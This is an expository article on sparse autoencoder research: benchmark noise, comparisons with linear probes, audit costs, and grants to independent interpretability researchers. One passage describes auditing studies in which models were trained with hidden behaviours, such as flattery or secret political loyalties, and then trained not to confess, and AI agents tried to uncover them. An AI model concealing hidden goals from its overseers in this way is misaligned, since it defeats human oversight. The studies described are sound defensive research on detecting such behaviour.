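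The same researchers found that some broader metrics are also easy to score well on. On real activations, they trained SAEs whose directions or activation patterns stayed at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.69 on sparse probing and 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.72 and 0.90 for normal SAEs. This is a reason for caution about small differences on SAEBench, and Chanin has since examined how reliable its metrics are. The result doesn't prove that trained SAEs find nothing, because one version let each direction turn up to 37 degrees from its random start, which leaves some room for learning.

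### What SAE probes add to ordinary probes

SAEBench mostly compares SAEs with other SAEs, and its designers acknowledge that methods without SAEs do better on several of its tasks. Someone who wants to detect a concept can already use an ordinary probe. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) measured what an SAE adds, using 113 data sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player.

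For each data set, the researchers trained five kinds of ordinary classifier, from logistic regression to small neural networks, on Gemma-2-9B's activations on the last token. They chose the one that did best on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then repeated the selection with SAE probes added to the options. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on only the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes.

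Choosing methods on validation data was important. Suppose two probes are equally good, but their test scores vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02. A researcher who reports whichever scored higher on the test will gain about 0.011 on average without having improved anything. Kantamneni and Engels made this mistake at first. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes apparent wins on noisy data sets that they couldn't reproduce once they had to choose the method in advance.

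With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 data sets, but including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered the average test score. The team expected no gain here, since SAEs lose some information. They hoped SAE probes would help in harder conditions, where a short list of meaningful latents might stop a probe from learning the wrong thing.

| Condition | What the researchers changed | Effect of SAE probes |
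|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | From 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Label noise | Flipped up to half of the training labels | No gain over logistic regression |
| Domain shift | Tested on altered text, such as translations, in eight data sets | Often worse than logistic regression |

One of the domain-shift failures has a clear cause. One latent recognised sentences that mention a living room almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC was only 0.64 on French translations because it didn't respond to the French phrase. The latent's published description could have been "mentions of living rooms", and a researcher would have had no reason to doubt it until they tested the latent in another language.

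The most encouraging result for SAEs came from using every token in a prompt. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one biology task when they took each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their data sets, and the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes in that comparison still had only the last token. The team then built a stronger baseline that also reads the whole prompt:

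score = Σ aₜ (xₜ · v), where the weights aₜ are the softmax of xₜ · q

Here xₜ is the list of activations on token t, and the softmax turns the numbers xₜ · q into positive weights that add up to 1. Training adjusts q to pick out the relevant tokens and v to detect the concept in them. Against this baseline, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%, from about 12 wins to about 5 on 60 data sets. The drop came entirely from putting more effort into the baseline.

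The study's most direct evidence about tuning comes from comparing eight SAE designs, from the original ReLU SAE of 2023 to the Matryoshka SAE of December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better as probes, but the trend wasn't statistically significant and the gain was much smaller than the variation between SAEs. Probing may be an insensitive test, so this doesn't rule out a small benefit. Among the Gemma Scope SAEs, the sparser ones made worse probes, although sparsity counts in an SAE's favour on the frontier.

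### Harmful requests in an unfamiliar form

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a single task in more depth. They wanted to detect harmful user requests from a model's activations. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test prompts included harmful requests disguised in ways the training data didn't contain, and harmless requests that looked harmful. The team predicted that SAE probes would cope better because they expected a probe built from a few clean concepts to have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns.

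Instead, an ordinary linear probe did better on the unfamiliar prompts, with an AUC of 0.999. No single SAE latent could fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fit it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

The problem was partly that the SAEs discarded relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on an SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, its AUC fell by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. This is some evidence that better reconstruction would help. But loss recovered is an average over all kinds of text, so the team couldn't have used it to tell whether the missing information concerned harmful intent.

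It was also hard for SAEs to outperform the linear probe on this test, because the probe was already almost perfect and the team had used SAEs to clean its training data. For example, a latent for question marks revealed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. Without that discovery, the probe might have learned to treat the absence of a question as a sign of harm. The team thinks it could probably have found the problem in other ways, given more time.

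These results contributed to DeepMind's decision to cut back its SAE research without abandoning SAEs. Smith and colleagues were worried by how hard it had been to find a convincing case where SAEs beat good baselines.

### Whether even a perfect SAE would win

A commenter on Kantamneni and Engels's post argued that even an ideal SAE, with no reconstruction error and one latent for every feature, could do worse at probing than the raw activations. Some concepts may depend on many features at once. If the quantity to predict is the sum of 100 independent features with equal variance, a probe limited to 16 perfect latents can explain at most 16% of its variance, while a linear probe on the raw activations can use all 100 features. The model also might not represent a concept directly at the one layer the study used for every task. An ordinary probe can often still predict the concept there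 by combining weakly related features, but a probe limited to a few latents can't.

Smith and colleagues later had similar doubts. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, and it partly depends on the labellers' values. Accidental patterns in the data can also have their own clean latents, so using only a few latents may not favour the right ones.

A commenter in the thread accepted that the probing results matter little to someone who wants SAEs only for finding features. But they replied that SAEs are still much less useful in practice if they capture the model's own concepts and those aren't the ones people need. Both points are fair. Losing to a linear probe shows that an SAE is the wrong tool for that task, but it is only weak evidence about whether the SAE has described the model correctly.

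Linear probes have weaknesses too. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) examines new combinations of familiar concepts. For example, the training data might pair concept A with B and B with C, while the test pairs A with C. When a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, a linear probe can fit the training combinations well and fail badly on the new one. The paper recommends improving sparse coding instead of abandoning it for linear probes. DeepMind's near-perfect probe shows that linear probes don't always fail on unfamiliar data, so researchers choosing a method need to test it on the kind of unfamiliar data they expect.

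### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) give the most developed defence of SAEs in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. Like Nanda, they distinguish between concepts that a researcher can already name and concepts that the researcher hopes to discover. For example, to learn what makes people engage with news headlines, Movva and others trained an SAE on numerical representations of text, picked out the latents that best predicted engagement and had a language model describe each one. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or older methods of text analysis, and people who rated the hypotheses found them more helpful.

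An unreliable latent can still be useful for generating hypotheses. If a latent leads a researcher to suspect that protests attract readers, the researcher can label the headlines directly and test the idea without the SAE. Absorption causes a latent to miss some examples, which would ruin it as a detector but may only weaken the initial evidence for a hypothesis. Other researchers have used SAEs to find differences between versions of a model and to discover that one set of human preference data favoured toxic responses.

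SAEs also helped Kantamneni and colleagues find errors in data. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, and many of the sentences where it differed from the labels in a well-known grammar data set were indeed ungrammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 examples, the result differed from the label for a quarter of them. Another latent revealed that AI-written passages in a second data set tended to end with a full stop, while human ones tended to end with a space. The team later found both problems with logistic regression, so SAEs weren't necessary, but SAEs were considerably easier to use because websites already describe many latents. Kantamneni and Engels also doubt that their simpler method would have found a misleading pattern that was only the second or third most important.

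Auditing games, such as the hidden-goal exercise, are a more demanding test of discovery. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) found that SAEs consistently raised an AI auditor's success rate, but by less than the best methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs.

In a larger test, however, SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and then trained them not to confess. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many varied texts for the target model to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%.

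This result weakens the defence, because the agent didn't know in advance what it was looking for. But it tests only one way of using SAEs. The agent received lists of active latents from 50 generic prompts, which may not have triggered the hidden behaviour, and it wasn't a very capable model by late 2026 standards. The researchers also found that some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. The benchmark does show that discovery has strong baselines too, and anyone who claims that SAEs are good at it should compare them with asking the model many different questions.

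*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) reports a positive result on a task that has little to do with discovery. It uses SAE latents to match equivalent statements in different formal languages for mathematical proofs. Compared with the model's ordinary activations, the latents improved the matching score by 0.03 from Lean to Isabelle, 0.14 from Lean to Metamath and 0.30 from Lean to HOL Light. On seven programming languages, they helped little or not at all, and always scored below a baseline that compares strings. So the distinction between known and unknown concepts is a helpful guide, but it doesn't predict every result.

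### A small change with a diagnosis behind it

Matryoshka SAEs have features of both tool-tuning and conceptual bets. The change is as small as a tuning change, since a few lines of code add up several reconstruction errors instead of using one. But someone who tuned only for the frontier would have rejected it. Nabeshima began with an explanation of how sparsity damages general concepts, which implied that the nested loss should reduce absorption but would probably worsen the usual score. People associate this sort of reasoning with conceptual work, though it required no new theory of what networks represent and Nabeshima could test it on a toy model first.

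Smith and colleagues singled out Matryoshka SAEs as a hopeful sign and recommended similar projects, which find the cause of a known flaw, make a change that should fix it and check that the flaw has shrunk. They did this themselves for latents that are active on a large share of tokens and are often hard to interpret. JumpReLU's penalty depends only on the average number of active latents, so two latents that are each active on 15% of tokens receive the same total penalty as one active on 29% and another on 1%. The team added a penalty on the square of each latent's frequency. The squares add up to 0.045 for the first pair and 0.084 for the second, so the new term penalizes very frequent latents more heavily. This removed most of them with a slight loss on the frontier, and interpretability stayed the same or improved once the team gave common latents more weight in the average.

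It is less certain that Matryoshka SAEs are more useful in practice. Kantamneni and colleagues included one in their comparison and found no significant gain in probing from newer designs. The absorption test covers only first letters, and separating concepts cleanly is a proxy for practical usefulness. A more direct test would give an investigator the same discovery problem with a Matryoshka SAE, a BatchTopK SAE or no SAE, and count the hidden behaviours found with equal effort. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their agent and models, including some based on a 14-billion-parameter model, so an independent researcher could attempt this without training the target models from scratch.

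## Whether one person can tell an improvement from noise

Two SAEs will almost always get different scores, even if they are equally good. The scores depend on random choices in training, such as an SAE's starting weights, and in evaluation, such as which examples a benchmark draws. A number called a seed fixes these choices, so researchers call the resulting variation seed noise. A laboratory can reduce this noise by training many copies of each design and averaging their scores, but an independent researcher often has only one copy of each, and the gains they are trying to measure are usually small.

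Chanin, who helped write the SAEBench suite, audited six of its evaluations. Chanin rescored a single SAE with new seeds, tracked scores through training, and compared scores with known answers on artificial data.

### Scoring one SAE five times

The SAE came from Gemma Scope and had about 65,000 latents. Chanin ran each evaluation on it five times. Since the SAE never changed, any difference between runs was noise.

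sae-probes, which SAEBench added after its first release, was one of the least noisy evaluations. It uses the 113 data sets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected and scores probes limited to k latents. At k = 5, the average accuracy was 0.800, with a standard deviation of 0.002 across the five runs.

One of the noisiest metrics was targeted probe perturbation (TPP). It trains a probe for each of several classes, such as professions, and deletes the N latents that matter most to one probe. If this lowers the nurse probe's accuracy by 12 points and the other probes' accuracy by 3 points on average, the score is the difference, 0.09. With N = 50, the average score was 0.094 and the standard deviation was 0.021.

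These standard deviations show how large a gap has to be before it means anything. Let s be the standard deviation of one score. If a researcher scores two equally good SAEs once each, the gap between them has a standard deviation of s√2, because both scores vary. With s known exactly, 95% of such gaps would be smaller than 1.96 × s√2, or about 2.77s. But five runs give only a rough estimate of s, and the t-distribution allows for this by raising 1.96 to 2.78:

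minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × s√2 ≈ 3.93s

For sae-probes at k = 5 this is 0.008, so a new SAE that scored 0.805 against 0.800 would not be evidence of an improvement. For TPP with 50 latents it is 0.083 and the average score is 0.094, so a new design would have to nearly double that score before a single comparison counted as evidence.

Averaging several runs of each SAE helps. With S runs each, the formula in Chanin's appendix is

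minimum reliable difference = t × s√(2/S)

where t also shrinks as S grows. The multiplier on s falls to 2.27 with three runs and 1.46 with five. (The appendix's text gives 1.6 and 1.0, which leave out the √2 in its own formula.)

| Metric | Average score | Minimum reliable difference, one run each | Three runs each | Five runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
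| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Original sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 | 0.048 | 0.031 |

Detecting a 10% improvement in TPP would take about 40 runs of each SAE. Each run takes 20 to 40 minutes on an H100, so comparing two SAEs would take 27 to 53 hours. The thresholds are only a guide for other SAEs, because the noise varied by up to a factor of two across the four that Chanin tested.

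### Scores that fall during training

A metric with little noise can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, and scored them at 28 points during training. Most metrics rose, but TPP with 50 or more latents fell for all four SAEs. Spurious correlation removal (SCR), at its standard setting of 10 latents, fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Judged by either score, those SAEs would have been better if training had stopped early.

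When a score falls, the SAE itself may have gotten worse, so the drop doesn't prove that the metric is bad. Larger dictionaries made most SAEs worse at separating concepts, and longer training could conceivably do the same. Researchers can only tell whether the problem is in the SAE or the metric by testing on data with known answers.

### SynthSAEBench

The artificial data come from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, who invented a dictionary of 16,384 features and packed it into 768 dimensions. Each artificial activation is a sum:

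a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is its strength, which is zero for most features, and b is a fixed offset. The program draws a number from a bell curve for each feature, and the feature is active if the number exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 0.25 for a feature that should be active 40% of the time and 3.29 for one that should be active 0.05% of the time. The draws are slightly correlated, so some features tend to appear together. Active features get a random strength, usually around 4 or 5.

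The program also arranges most of the features (10,880) in a hierarchy of 128 trees. A feature can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" requires "dog", and at most one child of each parent can be active at once. With these constraints, 34 features are active on average. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that real SAEs are also too small for the models they describe.

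Two scores compare an SAE with the true features. One of them, F1, measures how well latents are active when their features are present and inactive otherwise. Suppose a feature is present in 100 activations, and its closest latent is active on 120, including 90 of those 100. The latent's precision is 90/120, or 0.75, and its recall is 90/100, or 0.9. F1 combines them as 2 × 0.75 × 0.9 / (0.75 + 0.9), about 0.82, and the benchmark averages this over all latents.

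The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) tests the directions instead. It pairs each latent with a different true feature to maximize total similarity, then averages the pairs' cosine similarities. Two latents that copy the same feature can't both be matched to it.

Noise is a much smaller problem here. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAEs at each setting, and for most designs the spread among the five was too small to see on a graph. Each SAE took 15 to 20 minutes to train on an H100, which costs less than a dollar. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88, while ordinary probes trained with the correct labels reached 0.974.

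Every feature in this benchmark is a direction by construction, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SAEs' failures can't be explained only by models storing features in some other way. That seems right, but real models may not share the benchmark's assumptions, so a design that does well on it has passed only a minimum test.

Chanin used the benchmark to test the metrics on 35 trained SAEs and one perfect artificial SAE with the true features. On features that the SAEs had room to learn, sparse probing ranked the SAEs in roughly the same order as MCC, with rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87. TPP's correlation with MCC was about zero at its standard setting. SCR's was 0.65 with 10 latents but −0.64 with 500. Even with 10 latents, the perfect SAE had a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using TPP and SCR.

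This weakens part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs, because TPP and SCR were two of the five SAEBench metrics on which they did best. They keep their lead on the other three, and they had the best F1 and MCC on SynthSAEBench. These results are good support, although SynthSAEBench has the kind of hierarchy that the nested loss was designed for.

Even sae-probes can't detect a broken decoder, because it never uses the decoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a working SAE, so that every latent was active at the right times but had another latent's direction. The SAE's sae-probes score stayed at 0.881, but its score on RAVEL, which edits one fact about an entity and checks the others, fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Anyone who changes how decoder directions are learned also needs a metric like RAVEL.

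### Similar SAEs and different winners

A researcher who tunes tools usually has to compare variants of one design. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each from three seeds. The variants differed only in how many nested lengths each training step used. Chanin could then divide the variation in every score among the variant, the training seed and the point in training.

On the original sparse probing test at k = 1, the variant accounted for 5% of the variation in scores and the training seed for 71%. A different variant scored best with each of the three seeds. Rescoring the same SAEs wouldn't fix this, because the noise comes from training.

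Only seven of 34 metrics separated the variants reliably, meaning the variant accounted for more than 20% of the variation. In a simulation of pure noise, a metric exceeded 20% less than once in 1,000 trials. Four of the seven were basic measures of reconstruction and how many latents were in use. The others were sae-probes at k = 1 and k = 5, and RAVEL's main score.

So the steadiest scores are mostly the least informative about usefulness. Here, with every seed, the reconstruction measures were best for one nested length, but sae-probes at k = 5 was best for two. Across the more informative metrics, the average rank correlation was 0.44 when Chanin compared very different SAEs and only 0.08 for these similar ones.

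The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from only three seeds on one language model. The SAEs were also trained on only 300 million tokens, and longer training might have separated the variants further. But an individual would use about that many tokens for a first comparison.

### The bill for one convincing comparison

Chanin estimates that properly testing one change to an SAE's design costs $1,000 or more. The running times in the audit show how the total can get that high when a training run costs $9. The estimates below are for comparing a changed design with a baseline on Gemma-2-2B, at November's H100 price of $2.84 an hour. They leave out failed runs and about $1.50 per SAE for the commercial model that grades interpretability.

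| Comparison | SAEs | Training | Evaluation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seed, one L0, 300 million tokens | 2 | $17 | $9 to $18 | $26 to $35 |
| Five seeds, one L0, 300 million tokens | 10 | $85 | $43 to $90 | $130 to $175 |
| Five seeds, three L0s, 300 million tokens | 30 | $256 | $128 to $270 | $380 to $530 |
| Five seeds, three L0s, 1.5 billion tokens | 30 | $1,022 | $128 to $270 | $1,150 to $1,290 |

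A researcher can cut training costs by training many SAEs at once on the same activations. Dropping TPP and SCR saves up to half of the evaluation time. With both changes, a careful test at 300 million tokens might cost $150 to $250, which a small grant can cover. The full-length test would still use a large part of that grant, which also has to pay for ideas that fail.

Trying many ideas also makes it more likely that noise will pass for an improvement. Suppose a researcher tests 20 changes that do nothing. Each has a 2.5% chance of appearing better by more than the minimum reliable difference, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look like a real improvement. The safeguard that takes the least compute is to retrain the apparent winner and the baseline with new seeds and report only the result from those new runs.

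A large enough effect makes all of this easier. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a theoretical weakness of ordinary encoders. An encoder that reads each latent along one fixed direction can't fully account for how evidence for one feature makes an overlapping feature less likely. For example, if a lawn and a roof are both wet, rain explains both, so it becomes less likely that a sprinkler was on. The paper's method, BeFOND, replaces the encoder with a process that finds the active latents over several steps, in which overlapping latents suppress one another.

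They tested BeFOND on SynthSAEBench first and then on Gemma-2-2B. With 524,000 latents and k = 1, BeFOND scored 0.789 on sae-probes and a Matryoshka SAE scored 0.774, each with a standard deviation of 0.002 across training seeds. With three seeds for BeFOND and five for the Matryoshka SAE, the smallest reliable difference is about 0.004, and the gain of 0.015 is nearly four times that.

The same comparison would have been much harder on a small budget. With 16,000 latents, BeFOND scored 0.771 and the Matryoshka dictionary scored about 0.768, judging by the reported gains from enlarging it. A researcher who could train only the smaller dictionaries might have seen that gap of 0.003 and reasonably given up. BeFOND also had nine authors, including Chanin, from five institutions, so it isn't a model for a solo project.

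### Whether conceptual claims are easier to check

A good conceptual claim often predicts an effect much larger than the variation between random seeds. If seven points fall around a circle at random, the chance that they are in the order of the days of the week, in either direction, is 1 in 360. One clear plot of the days in order is therefore better evidence than many small gains on a benchmark. But a researcher who looks at 360 independent arrangements, from different layers or models, should expect to find about one in the right order by luck. Researchers can avoid this problem without extra work by naming the layer and the concept in advance.

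Another control is to repeat the analysis on the same architecture with random weights instead of trained ones, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends. The title refers to a well-known brain-scanning study in which careless statistics showed activity in a dead fish. For probes, this control removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects substantially smaller. It needs no training, so an individual can nearly always run it.

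Claims that depend on particular latents need a further check. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data from different seeds shared only about 30% of their features. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) trained six SAEs from one seed because latent number 500 would otherwise mean something different in each. The problem may be milder than the 30% suggests. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes later work in which the unstable features carried little of the signal and together covered regions that did reappear across seeds. A researcher whose argument depends on one latent can train a second SAE from a different seed for about $9 and check whether the latent reappears.

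Circuits have a similar weakness. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that a circuit found in a single analysis can be unstable and could give people unjustified confidence in a model's safety. Repeating the search on fresh samples of text is usually feasible. It is harder to check whether a mechanism exists across language models, because that requires several models trained from different seeds, which developers rarely release. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points individuals to Pythia and OLMo 2, two of the few public model families that allow this comparison.

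The greater difficulty for conceptual work is agreeing on what counts as success. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of statistics, notes that researchers can test a proposed circuit by intervening on it, but have no accepted way to judge whether an explanation is complete or will generalize. Someone could prove that a circle exists and still not know how much of the model's behaviour it explains. One person can therefore separate a bold conceptual claim from noise more easily than a small tool improvement, but will find it harder to turn the claim into a result that others accept as progress. If a conceptual project ends in a small gain on SAEBench, the gain is hard to separate from noise and the project is still hard to establish as progress.

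### What better benchmarks would change

The newer version of sparse probing uses 113 data sets instead of five and chooses the probe's settings more carefully. On the same SAE at k = 1, these changes cut the minimum reliable difference from 0.035 to 0.004. A researcher would have to average about 40 runs of the older version on each SAE to match that. The newer version is also faster once the model's activations are stored. Chanin suggests improving other metrics in the same way and using reproducible methods to choose which latents to score.

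In *CE-Bench*, Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) removed another source of noise, the language model that grades explanations. Their benchmark compares an SAE's activations on 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories, such as two very different accounts of the same subject. They validated it against SAEBench's interpretability scores, and the two benchmarks ordered 77% of pairs of SAEs the same way. But they chose the weight of one term in the score to maximise that agreement on the same SAEs they used to report it. Agreement with SAEBench also can't show that CE-Bench corrects any of SAEBench's mistakes.

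Reducing noise won't help if a benchmark's average doesn't reflect the latents that matter. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, point out that most metrics weight every latent equally, although a few latents supply a disproportionate share of the activation. In the median SAE they examined, the ten most frequent latents, out of thousands, supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input. These dominant latents were also less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. An SAE could therefore get a good average from latents that hardly matter, and fixing the ones people rely on might barely change its score. Zhang and Wang propose giving dominant latents more weight.

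Tool-tuning would suit individuals much better if researchers had steadier metrics that they had checked against known answers. The number of runs a comparison needs grows with the square of the noise, so halving the noise in both training and evaluation would cut the cost of a $1,000 test to about $250. Halving only the evaluation noise would save less, because the researcher would still have to retrain the SAEs.

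## What grants to individuals produced

Funders have paid individuals for both small tool improvements and conceptual bets, and a few funders publish the applications, their own reasoning and the grantees' later updates. On Manifund, many grants come from regrantors, who each get a budget to award at their own discretion and usually explain their choices publicly. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a charitable fund for work on AI safety and other long-term risks, publishes periodic reports on what it supported and why.

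### Five months to improve SAEs

Glen Taggart's 2024 grant is the clearest case of a funder paying one person to tune a tool. His Manifund proposal asked for $9,000 a month in salary and $2,000 a month for computing. He received $55,025. Nanda gave $55,000 of that, enough for exactly five months at the proposed rate. More than four-fifths of the grant paid for Taggart's time. The computing budget was reasonable, since at November 2026 prices $2,000 a month would cover eight to thirteen careful short comparisons of a new SAE with a baseline.

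Taggart wanted to test and build on published ideas, including Gated SAEs, his own ProLU, the square-root penalty and changes from Anthropic and DeepMind. He also had more speculative ideas, such as deeper encoders, hierarchical SAEs, other ways to train the gates in Gated SAEs, and an unpublished method for resetting unused latents. He described these speculative ideas as unlikely to work but valuable if they did, as people usually describe conceptual bets. If one of them improved the frontier enough, he would check that its latents were interpretable, refine it and write it up.

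Nanda funded Taggart mainly because of ProLU, which Taggart had already published. Nanda thought it identified a real flaw in SAE training, and he liked its careful comparison of frontiers because it suggested that Taggart would present convincing evidence for any later discovery. Nanda also credited Taggart with training SAEs on a range of models and layers, but the runs described in *ProLU* all used one layer of GPT-2.

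Nanda also had reservations about the grant. This research is much easier inside a lab, Anthropic already had several people working on how to train and scale SAEs, and Taggart had little track record. Nanda is wary of junior people doing independent research because they often lack structure, accountability, feedback and stability, and encouraged Taggart to find collaborators and ideally a mentor. Nanda also worried that the grant might produce "half-baked research threads, with no public write-up or clear conclusions".

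Personal circumstances interrupted Taggart's work. He later reported that his software had made experiments fast to run and that he had some exciting results he still meant to follow up. In June 2026, the only post on his Alignment Forum profile was still *ProLU*, which he had posted before the grant. He may well have useful results, but other researchers can't build on them until he publishes. This is close to the outcome Nanda feared, but it is hardly evidence against tool-tuning, since the same interruption would have stopped a conceptual project.

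### What became of ProLU

DeepMind's team published Gated SAEs in the same month as *ProLU*, and a commenter under *ProLU* wrote that people at OpenAI had been working on very similar things. Gao and colleagues point out that the ProLU function had already appeared as TRec in 2014 and as JumpReLU in 2019.

The overlap with Gated SAEs reduced ProLU's impact, as Nanda acknowledged, but the accidental duplication still had some value. The DeepMind team thanked Taggart because his success with a similar method made it more confident in its own results. Independent confirmation is useful when benchmark scores are so noisy, though few people would choose to spend months providing it.

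Later researchers mostly used ProLU as a point of comparison, as OpenAI's team did when evaluating TopK. SAEBench's tests did not include it. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) has a separate entry for it, and *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) cites it. There is no clear sign that anyone has used ProLU SAEs to study a model, the kind of use that made BatchTopK and JumpReLU valuable.

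The idea of a learned threshold for each latent spread through JumpReLU SAEs and Gemma Scope. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe JumpReLU SAEs as closely related to ProLU. But JumpReLU SAEs are just as close to Gated SAEs, so the DeepMind team could have developed them from its own earlier work. Taggart's ProLU post probably deserves only a little of the credit.

### Grants to compare, build and maintain tools

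In *Train great open-source sparse autoencoders*, former DeepMind researcher Tom McGrath asked for $10,000 to compare competing ways of training SAEs. He planned to use the best method to train public SAEs for GPT-2 and then for models of about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Nanda thought the comparison would be highly valuable because people were proposing changes with "wildly varying amounts of rigour" and rarely checked how those changes worked together.

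Nanda gave only $4,000, and one other donor added $25. DeepMind's team was already looking into combining Gated SAEs with Anthropic's changes and hoped to release its own SAEs, which it later did as Gemma Scope. A regrantor who works at a laboratory can therefore warn an individual about competing work that the laboratory hasn't announced.

A donor later asked McGrath for an update, and he hasn't posted one on Manifund. He did contribute to SAE research in a way that wouldn't appear in a list of his papers. Rajamanoharan and colleagues thank him and Tom Conerly for finding errors in an early version of the appendix that contains the JumpReLU pseudocode. This would have helped anyone who copied the code.

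Grants for software have produced more visible results. In July 2023, Manifund regrantors gave Joseph Bloom $25,000 for six months of independent research and $2,500 to Neuronpedia, which was then developing a game. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, Bloom used the money to release SAELens and to work with DeepMind on Gemma Scope, among other projects. Neuronpedia dropped the game and built open-source interpretability tools that DeepMind and Anthropic use. Bloom now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute.

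TransformerLens has also depended on small grants. Longterm Wiki's *6-month salary to build & enhance open-source mechanistic interpretability tooling* records a $50,000 LTFF grant to Bryce Meyer in April 2023 and $30,000 in bridge funding for TransformerLens in July 2025. Nanda gave $13,000 in bridge funding and $6,800 to support SAELens and related projects. In Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research Projects*, Nanda wrote that the team was losing its main member with a research background. Nanda had asked David Chanin to apply, partly because of Chanin's earlier work on feature absorption.

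Both libraries already had users when these later grants arrived, so their popularity is weak evidence of what the money achieved. Maintenance grants keep software working as models change, and their value would be obvious only if the funding stopped. Bloom's grant is better evidence because it paid for time in which he released something new.

### Grants for newer ideas

The LTFF began supporting Logan Smith before SAEs were an established method for language models. It paid Smith $40,000 every six months for two years, about $160,000 in all, and also supported Hoagy Cunningham. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) lists one of Smith's stipends as funding to build language-model tools that would give alignment researchers feedback and generate content. Smith, Cunningham and their collaborators instead became known for a 2023 paper that used SAEs to find interpretable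 directions in language models.

Linch Zhang, who wrote that part of the report, counted the SAE work by independent researchers and Anthropic among the most meaningful advances in AI safety and interpretability that year. A senior researcher who read a draft strongly disagreed, and thought that only Anthropic's evidence, published at around the same time, was strong enough to justify further work on SAEs. Zhang found the objection plausible but not overwhelming, and admitted not having the expertise to judge it.

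A conceptual bet can therefore overlap with a laboratory's work, just as ProLU did. If the senior researcher is right, SAEs would probably have become popular without the LTFF's grants, and the grants' main benefit may have been the people they trained. Zhang believed that Anthropic later hired some of the SAE researchers the fund had supported. By June 2024, Cunningham, one of the people behind the original bet, was checking improvements to the tool as co-author of a comparison of TopK, Gated and ordinary SAEs for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*.

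Steering vectors had a similar start. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the LTFF gave $115,411 to a team led by Alex Turner to work on them. The fund later paid Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid $40,000 to turn blog posts on steering and on a maze-solving network into academic papers. Oliver Habryka, a fund manager, had long disagreed with the direction of Turner's research but considered the grants to Turner probably among the fund's best in recent years. He thought it was more important to reward good work in a direction he expected to fail than work whose effects he could already predict.

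Habryka described steering as an "obvious thing to try that could maybe help", and it has proved very practical, as Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed. The work needed only a new idea about how to change the behaviour of neural networks and a quick way to test it, not a complete theory of the networks.

Four MATS scholars received $16,047 for computing to scale up gradient routing, a promising method, before the deadline for ICLR, a large machine learning conference. Gradient routing controls which parts of a network each piece of training data can change, so that a capability develops in a known place. The team published a paper and wrote in a Manifund update that the money was critical for one set of results. The extra experiments also showed where the method might struggle on larger language models. Two members later wrote a research agenda and advised two more projects without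 pay.

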